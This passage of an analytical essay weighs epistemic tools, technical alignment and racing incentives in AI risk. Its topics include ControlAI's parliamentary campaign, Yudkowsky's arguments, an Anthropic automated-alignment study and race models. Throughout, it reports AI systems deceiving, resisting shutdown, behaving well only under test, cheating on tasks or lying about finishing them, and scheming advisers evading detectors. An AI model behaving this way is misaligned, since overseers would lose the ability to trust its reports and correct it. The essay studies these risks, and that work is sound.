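After writing out his list, Dai felt some hopelessness about making all of these problems legible to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. He sees some hope in future AI advisers, something like an epistemic tool, that could understand the problems and help. But many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, where training gets little feedback. Dai thinks that AI's weakness in philosophy is itself an illegible problem that few people work on. A commenter wondered whether anyone could improve an AI's philosophical ability separately from its general capabilities, since reasoning precisely and noticing one's own confusion are close to the core of what makes an AI capable.

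Dai also describes a less demanding approach, which came out of a discussion with another writer, Will Petillo. Decision makers could learn that there are probably important safety problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, so it is very risky to base deployment decisions only on the problems they know about. Someone could make this point without explaining any particular problem. But it would be hard to act on, because a leader who accepts it has no list of problems to work through and so no obvious point at which deployment becomes acceptable.

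Dai makes a related criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, which has turned from research to public outreach. In a reply below his first essay, he says MIRI concentrates too much on AI takeover caused by misalignment. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep holding back AI development, although other serious problems would remain. The same risk applies to ControlAI, whose case rests mainly on humanity losing control.

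### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that García Martínez, a ControlAI employee, held with UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and parliamentarians attended 126 of them. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with the House of Lords, and 22% with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to do so.

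ControlAI asked each of them to support a public statement. The statement cites experts and company heads who consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Several staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. The number then grew with each round of briefings. Once there were 40 to 50, supporters began introducing colleagues and signing became easier. García Martínez calls this building common knowledge.

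In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, uses the campaign to argue against indirect strategies. He says most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Yet, in his view, policy organisations act as if persuasion were the bottleneck, so they worry about looking respectable and about the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians consider acceptable. He wants these organisations to get lawmakers' attention first, tell them plainly about extinction and how to prevent it, and leave compromises until every politician has been told. By his account, experts had warned that the subject was too extreme, but 112 of the more than 150 lawmakers briefed then backed the campaign. One reader replied that he didn't know who those experts were or what exactly they had said.

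García Martínez similarly argues for moving effort from research to advocacy. Lawmakers have small staffs and little time to read technical papers, while four technology companies employed 299 US federal lobbyists in 2024.

The older caution arose because people in the field feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts. Telling powerful people that a technology could overwhelm every government also tells them how powerful it would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide audience and helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

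Alfour and García Martínez are arguing with policy organisations and researchers, but their reasoning also applies to epistemic tools. A lawmaker who has never heard of AI takeover won't ask a forecaster how likely it is. A tool can at best help answer that question after a briefing has raised it.

A briefing can persuade lawmakers without being accurate, a weakness that a good tool might not have. ControlAI moved its later conversations towards a ban, arguing that nobody can develop superintelligence safely. Many alignment researchers are working to prove that wrong. A busy lawmaker can't easily check who is right, so a signature doesn't show that the briefing was accurate. García Martínez insists on telling every party the same thing, which guards against manipulation but not against honest mistakes.

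### What the briefings achieved

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which compares the campaign with others in the UK, reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. ControlAI found almost all of them by approaching strangers. Ninety-three sat in Westminster, split about equally between the two houses, so roughly 7% of the 650 MPs had signed. That is a lot for a small organisation with no contacts in Parliament, though the lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than the rest. Signing was also fairly easy, since the statement only called on ministers to do what they had already promised.

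ControlAI also worked in other countries. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026). It takes credit for a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament, at which its leaders testified. *Best practices already exist*, an essay arguing that political will is now the bottleneck, credits a single ControlAI employee with prompting the hearings. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators later backed a call for an international ban (AI Governance Tracker, *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*).

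The clearest result came in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban AI systems able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or getting round the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also let the government monitor and restrict the technology's precursors. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). MPs were due to debate it on 13 November, but bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further without government support.

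It is hard to say how much of this the briefings caused. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so that can't explain the signatures collected by May. But García Martínez mentions other influences on lawmakers in that period, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Other campaigners were also active, and *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a separate open letter signed by 63 politicians.

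The September bill is harder to explain, because it followed both the briefings and the summer's incidents. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, himself credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who warned that AI could kill everyone, with waking lawmakers up. The briefings and the incidents may have needed each other. *Best practices already exist* describes an earlier warning that had little effect. Some people had expected that catching an AI pretending to share its developers' goals would shut the industry down, but when Anthropic published such a case, experts spent the following days debating whether it counted. On this view, a crisis changes policy only if lawmakers already understand what they are seeing. ControlAI can take credit for having a bill and a list of supporters ready when the crisis came.

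In the United States the link is weaker. ControlAI advised on the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed, according to *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi* on the Turkish news site Mynet. Both versions went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. By December the leading proposals were three other bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Miotti thinks only a ban on superintelligence would be enough.

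Voters probably influenced Congress more than any briefing did. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80% of Americans already wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed progress, and notes that federal policy kept removing barriers for the industry.

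President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says he thinks those numbers will be hard to reach at today's level of concern. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so campaigners will need at least 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat votes to override.

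## The view that technical alignment is the main constraint

Some researchers see technical alignment as the main constraint because nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI system safe. They argue that without a method that works, lawmakers and others who understood the danger would foresee the catastrophe but be unable to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, put this bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think at least as well as people in nearly every field, to kill everyone.

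### Why better debate would not stop a reckless developer

Yudkowsky would count it as a success to build a system that could carry out one decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible in principle. He says that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

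Researchers have to find those methods for themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks they will get only one try, because a failure with a system that can kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. They also face a deadline, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a careful leader who declines to build the system only postpones the disaster.

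He concludes that someone must align a system powerful enough for a "pivotal act", an action that stops everybody else from building an unaligned AGI. To show roughly how much power this would take, he gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models, though he doesn't recommend it. He thinks something very like an epistemic tool would fall short of that standard. He writes that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to provide "scientifically literate arguments about everything" would be cool, but would not prevent Facebook AI Research, his example of a reckless developer, from destroying the world six months later.

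The objection applies even to an excellent tool. Suppose that ten companies could build a dangerous system, that AI-assisted debate persuades nine of them to stop, and that nobody can restrain the tenth. The debate has then corrected almost everyone's beliefs but delayed the system by only a few months.

Much depends on whether anyone can restrain the tenth company. In 2022 Yudkowsky allowed that restraint could lift the deadline if hardware and software progress both halted completely worldwide. Three years later he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, built their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around that exception. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development the only real path forward. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, the fifteen articles would prohibit superintelligence, require monitoring of training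 runs above 10²² arithmetic operations, and ban any above 10²⁴.

This remedy depends on persuading governments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the site, that no nation would reject a ban if it understood the threat. They think people who expect cheating imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They consider those odds badly wrong, and think leaders who expected to die would sincerely help enforce a treaty. But they leave open whether leaders will come to believe the danger is that great, so on their own account the obstacle to a halt is partly epistemic.

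Yudkowsky and Soares want strict monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against a state that presses ahead. A coalition of the strongest powers could then deter a leader who never accepted their argument. According to The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that if their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, didn't help bring about an effective treaty, anything else it achieved would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

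None of this means that the two men support AI tools for better reasoning. They say the argument for a halt isn't hard to follow, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes MIRI as expecting that the public might respond to a clear, unhedged case. They also see a halt as temporary. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that monitoring can't last forever and that making humans smarter could help to solve alignment. Persuading people to halt would give researchers more time, but they would still have to solve alignment. A halt alone would be what Carlsmith calls costly non-failure.

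### Whether a given model is aligned

Yudkowsky's textbook also shows how hard it is to separate ignorance from technical difficulty. It would contain only true statements, and reading it would remove the bottleneck without changing anyone's goals, incentives or powers. If that makes alignment an epistemic bottleneck, then so is every unsolved problem in science, and the term no longer helps anyone choose what to work on. A narrower reading distinguishes inventing a method from judging whether it has worked. Epistemic tools are meant more for judging, which is a large part of the difficulty of alignment.

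Judging a single model is already hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that developers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to rely instead on evidence such as honesty tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misbehave. Someone must then judge how much those results show about the model's behavior in real use.

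A model that recognises tests makes this harder, because it may behave well only during them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and has a test that catches 80% of misaligned models and passes every aligned one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. If half of the misaligned models that the test would otherwise catch recognise it and behave well, the test catches only 40%, and a pass lowers the chance to about 13%. If all of them recognise it and behave well, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

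Looking inside the model could help, but Yudkowsky warns against training on what the developer sees there, because training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that the detector misses. He also doubts that correctly detecting bad thoughts would achieve much, since knowing that a medium-strength system is planning to kill us doesn't let anyone build a stronger one that isn't.

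A verdict can stop a release, but developers who can measure a failure reliably can also try one fix after another and keep those that work. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic published a test of how far AI can take that process.

### Fixing failures that people can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three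 to five public benchmarks. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

Each method was scored by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If training raises a model from 60% to 90%, the method has closed 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which penalises lopsided improvement. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

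Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended audits, where an auditing tool tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

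For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while each researcher earned $150.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with 20% for people, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison and take it as evidence that agents can supply many promising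 methods for people to refine.

In another experiment, they started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. For these failures, good sets of measurements seem to have been scarcer than good ideas for training methods, and people had chosen and checked the measurements.

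The team also tried the method on a much larger system, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving it and, using about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The team presents this as an early trial of a weaker model aligning a stronger one. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so the supervisor was barely weaker than the model it was correcting.

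These results show little about superhuman systems. The agents could improve only what a benchmark or an automated audit already measured, and some failures of a more capable system may be new, very rare, or visible only after days of work. The team did not test whether the gains survive long training on other tasks. It also worked on failures with public benchmarks rather than harder problems, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the team says its agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

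### Whether AI-written alignment research is sound

Much alignment research has no score that measures progress. Some developers hope to use AI agents for it anyway, with each generation of agents helping to align the next. Before releasing a new generation, someone has to estimate the probability that it is scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

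The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new and powerful one. People make mistakes here too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make strange mistakes, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. They produce far more research than people can read closely, and their later arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

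Current models already cheat or lie sometimes when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

Sound studies can also add up to a false conclusion if they share a hidden assumption. Suppose that an assessor starts at even odds that a new model is scheming, and that each of ten papers halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems form their goals, and that the theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the papers are worthless. The probability is then about 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or roughly 10%, a hundred times higher. (The numbers are invented, but the case follows an example in the paper.)

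Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues don't expect alignment research to have the same chance to recover, because releasing a dangerous system might be what exposes the mistake. Yudkowsky similarly argues that we have only one try, though Bowkis and colleagues are more hopeful that further research could make automation trustworthy.

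In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Much of it looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Work that people can judge only by thinking about it is harder to evaluate, but he hopes that large amounts of automated experimental work could help to automate that too. A commenter worried that research on making AI more powerful may be easier to automate, since those researchers can always recover from a failure and try again. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

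This obstacle fits the narrower reading better than any other within alignment, because researchers could have a method that works and not know it, or trust one that doesn't work.

### How hard the problem is

Informed people disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky thinks that researchers using current techniques are on course to leave no survivors. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by a self-described alignment insider, puts the chance of doom at around 5%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on unresolved questions. A sympathetic *Book Review* accepts the book's thesis but would say only that everyone "probably" dies.

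A government that accepts the 5% figure may keep racing and fund more safety research, while one that accepts Yudkowsky's estimate has nothing to gain from winning the race. Finnveden expects accurate beliefs about takeover to more than halve the risk, and those beliefs would have to include an accurate view of how hard alignment is.

It is much less clear how anyone could find that out before building a dangerous system. Yudkowsky expects AI abilities to carry over to new situations better than good goals do. He argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a model with slightly wrong goals may act exactly as its developers want in every training case, so training has nothing to correct. He also roughly guesses that if models begin pretending to be aligned at a typical point among the problems of superintelligence, about half of those problems will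 appear only afterwards. Researchers can try to produce these later problems early in a laboratory, but only if they foresee them.

The automated-researcher study does little to settle this dispute, because both sides could have predicted its result. Optimists would expect easy fixes to work on small models and carry over to somewhat larger ones, as they did. Yudkowsky's argument also allows for this, because he predicts that some problems will return at higher capability levels after a first patch suppresses them.

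An AI research tool could still help by listing the claims each estimate depends on and collecting both sides' predictions about the next generation of models. Repeated wrong predictions would then count against the side that made them. But the tool could not supply observations of superhuman systems, which both sides need most.

### Scalable oversight and the choice of label

Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they cannot judge alone. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Suppose one claims that a 100,000-line program contains no back door. Its opponent names a function that looks like one. The first system explains why the function is harmless, and the opponent points to the line where that explanation fails. The judge then has to check only that line. If this works, developers can reward the system that was right, and so train it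 on work they could not have checked in full.

Other proposals also break a large judgement into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current versions would be enough to decide whether a powerful model is safe, because experts would still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and combining the answers would require knowing how their uncertainties are related. They propose tests in which non-experts use AI help on questions that experts can already answer. They also suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would be scored by how well a separate agent, seeing only those studies, could predict the conclusions of the originals.

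People classify this work differently. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, lists experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth among his main examples of epistemic work, and notes that they are closely related to scalable oversight. He includes them because better ways of judging AI answers help most where feedback is poor, as in policy and strategy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes scalable oversight as research on aligning models smarter than people. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the same experiment can improve a training signal and a person's judgement.

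Whether epistemic work deserves priority depends on which projects count as epistemic. Suppose a field has 100 people. Fifty develop training methods, 35 work on scalable oversight and on checking models and AI-written research, and 15 build forecasters and fact-checkers for decision makers. The epistemic share is 50% if oversight and checking count as epistemic work, and 15% if they count as alignment. A funder who wants a 30% share would cut epistemic work in the first case and double it in the second, even if their opinion of which projects are useful stayed the same.

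The labels also exaggerate the disagreement. Both camps could fund a debate experiment, and they differ mainly over projects that serve only one of the two goals, such as a forecasting service for ministers, which does nothing to align a model, or a new training method, which doesn't by itself help anyone judge whether it worked. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith treats the fields as complementary. He describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI helps with alignment research, risk evaluation, coordination and "epistemology" together.

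### Advisers that need aligning

A tool for better reasoning inherits the alignment problems of the model it runs on. How much this matters depends on whether users can check the answers. An assistant that traces a claim to its source requires little trust, because the reader can open the source. A tool that forecasts next month's events can build up a record of accuracy. But leaders most need advice on one-time decisions, such as whether to release an unusually capable model, and accuracy on ordinary questions may not predict accuracy on those.

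A scheming AI adviser could be accurate for years and mislead people only when it mattered. Finnveden acknowledges this danger. He proposes tests in which people receive deliberately misleading advice. If the advice fools them, he thinks scheming AI could probably mislead people even about events only days ahead, in situations it recognises as rare and important.

An adviser without hidden goals can go wrong too. In one thought experiment, a funder underestimates the risk from AI and wants a system that will point out its mistakes. It holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, but its judges always give the prize to a reassuring essay. A system that learns from those verdicts will learn to reassure. The usual reply is to train the system on problems with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over to harder problems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure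 whether the skill has carried over without a way to judge the answers to those harder problems.

Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty is more basic. He argues that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before carrying it out, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field, and if they can't, they have to trust it. That is too strong for some kinds of advice, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician can verify a proof that she could never have discovered. But advice on strategy seldom comes with a proof, and the only complete check may be to follow it and see what happens.

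Alignment researchers may in turn need epistemic tools. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that forecasting techniques could help people combine related pieces of evidence about whether a model is safe, and propose testing how well AI agents predict sets of connected events. But a forecaster that ran on the same model as the research agents would share their training data and many of their blind spots, so a developer could not treat its forecasts as independent evidence.

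## The view that incentives and enforcement are the main constraint

Even if alignment researchers could reliably tell a developer that its next model was unsafe, the developer might release it anyway. It might expect a rival to release a similar model first, or know that nobody could punish it. Some people think this is the usual situation, and that AI tools for better reasoning therefore address the wrong problem.

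In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why companies that would rather slow down together fail to do so.

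### Two races with full information

Imagine two developers who each choose whether to race or hold back. If no disaster happens and both made the same choice, each gains 50. If only one raced, it gains 90 and the other gains 10. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Both developers know that the probability of disaster is zero if neither races, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. These invented numbers give one developer the following expected gains in a mild race:

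| Mild race | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 50 | 9 |
| Developer races | 81 | 40 |

Racing gives each developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both race. Each then has an expected payoff of 40, when both could have had 50 by holding back, and the world faces a 20% risk of disaster. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A perfect epistemic tool would not help, because even if it showed one developer that the other would certainly hold back, that developer would race and get 81.

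*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing wrongly treat AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. One of its objections is that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If the rival simply copied the developer's choice, the developer would be choosing between 50 and 40, and would hold back. But a rival can copy only what it can see in time, so monitoring is important.

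Now suppose that the race is more dangerous and nothing else changes. One racer brings a 50% chance of disaster, and two bring 70%.

| Deadly race | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 50 | 5 |
| Developer races | 45 | 15 |

Each developer now does best by matching the other. It holds back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above two-thirds, and races if it thinks the chance is lower. At 60%, it expects 32 from holding back and 33 from racing. At 70%, it expects 36.5 from holding back and 36 from racing.

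A developer that mistakes the deadly race for the mild one will race, and so will one that understands the danger but thinks its rival doesn't. Two developers that both understand the danger may still race if each doubts that the other trusts it enough. A tool that raised each side's confidence in the other from 60% to 70% could change the outcome without changing either side's goals.

At a still higher level of danger, developers would not need to trust each other to hold back. If one developer racing created a 60% chance of disaster and two created a 95% chance, each would do better to hold back even if the other raced, with an expected gain of 4 instead of 2.5. Each would then need only an accurate view of the danger to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two states to make a similar argument, that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium if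 the costs of uncontrolled superintelligence exceed the benefits of winning.

People who emphasise beliefs and people who emphasise incentives disagree partly about how dangerous racing is. Finnveden's optimism about well-informed countries makes sense if racing is deadly, while his critics' pessimism makes sense if the danger is mild.

### How much danger a profit-seeking company accepts

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the invented gains with a company's stream of profits. Two companies develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, but using what already exists is safe. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. If another month of work would raise all of a company's later profits by 4%, the company keeps going as long as that month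 adds less than a 4% chance of disaster. Above 4%, it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too.

In the later Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company moves ahead of what safety research can handle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of racing raises a company's own profits at a rate of 40% and cuts its rival's at a rate of 20%, and that safety advances half as fast as a company at full speed. The result then depends on the annual rate of disaster once a company is ahead of safety:

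- Below 10%, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing forever.
- Between 10% and 20%, both racing and a safe pace can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.
- Above 20%, mutual racing breaks down, because a company gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

The two companies give up 10% growth in profits by slowing together, and one company gives up 20% by slowing alone. Below 10%, they are in something like the mild race, and between 10% and 20%, they are in something like the deadly one.

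These companies are fully informed, and they would still race at a 9% annual risk of a disaster that might kill everyone, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down. Accurate information could stop a company that races because it believes the risk is 5% when it is really 25%. If the risk really is 5%, accurate information gives the company no reason to stop, even if the public wants it to.

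Faster safety research also makes a safe pace easier to sustain in their model, because a company gives up less by waiting. This is one way progress on technical alignment could ease the incentive problem.

### When knowing more about rivals adds to the danger

All these companies can see how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that a race can be safer when the competitors can't see this.

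In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between zero and a maximum, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a successful rival is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team thinks losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

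The maximum capability represents how much skill matters. Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities run from 0 to 1 and a smaller one if they run from 0 to 10.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the safety levels at which no team could gain by changing its own. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
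|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information when enmity between teams is high and skill matters a lot. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if every other team is also weak, which is uncommon when skill matters a lot. If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and even two strong teams can be close. When enmity is lower and skill matters less, public information can be safer than private, as in the second row.

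In this model, the harmful information is about who is ahead. Every team knows exactly how much danger its own carelessness creates, and is careless anyway. The model therefore gives us reason to expect races even among people who understand the risk, and to be wary of tools that track rivals' progress. It gives us weaker reason to keep rivals ignorant of each other's progress, because secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, and the teams in their model have no way to make agreements.

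Their result also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a lead only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. At 6, the same lead gives it about 65%, and as decisiveness grows without limit, the smallest lead guarantees victory.

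Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races, above a decisiveness of about 6 in the example they plot. Discovering that the capability gap is wide makes both states compete less, while discovering that it is narrow makes them cut corners. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners helps little, so the reduction in competition has the larger effect. As in the earlier model, states that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

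It may be hard to judge whether an AI race would be decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will see a race as decisive when they expect fast and predictable progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates became more precise, American and British officials moved towards seeing the bomb as decisive between 1939 and 1942. If leaders come to see AI progress as equally predictable, better forecasts could make the race more dangerous in the same way.

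The Cold War includes examples of both public and secret capabilities. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made it public that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead of the United States, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. In the missile race, Soviet capabilities were secret. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, while the Soviet leader Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, but they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. A better estimate in 1957 might have slowed the early build-up, but the growth after 1961 suggests that correcting the estimate late did not stop the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are not an independent test of it.

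People in a laboratory race also respond to whether they are ahead or behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a preregistered study in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk. It tested whether the level of risk, participants' own taste for risk or the state of the race mattered most. According to the title, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. An accurate dashboard of who is ahead could therefore lead those behind to develop less safely.

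### Trust and the temptation to wait

Learning quickly that a rival has stopped should be safer than learning that it is close behind. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each company sees immediately when the other stops, and that each knows the other is rational. At a certain level of danger, a company can stop, confident that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither continues past that point.

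If a company stops racing and its rival is slow to find out, the company loses ground before the rival can respond. With a long enough delay, both companies may race forever, making disaster certain, even though both would have preferred to stop together. Finding out sooner makes stopping possible again, but it also tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first.

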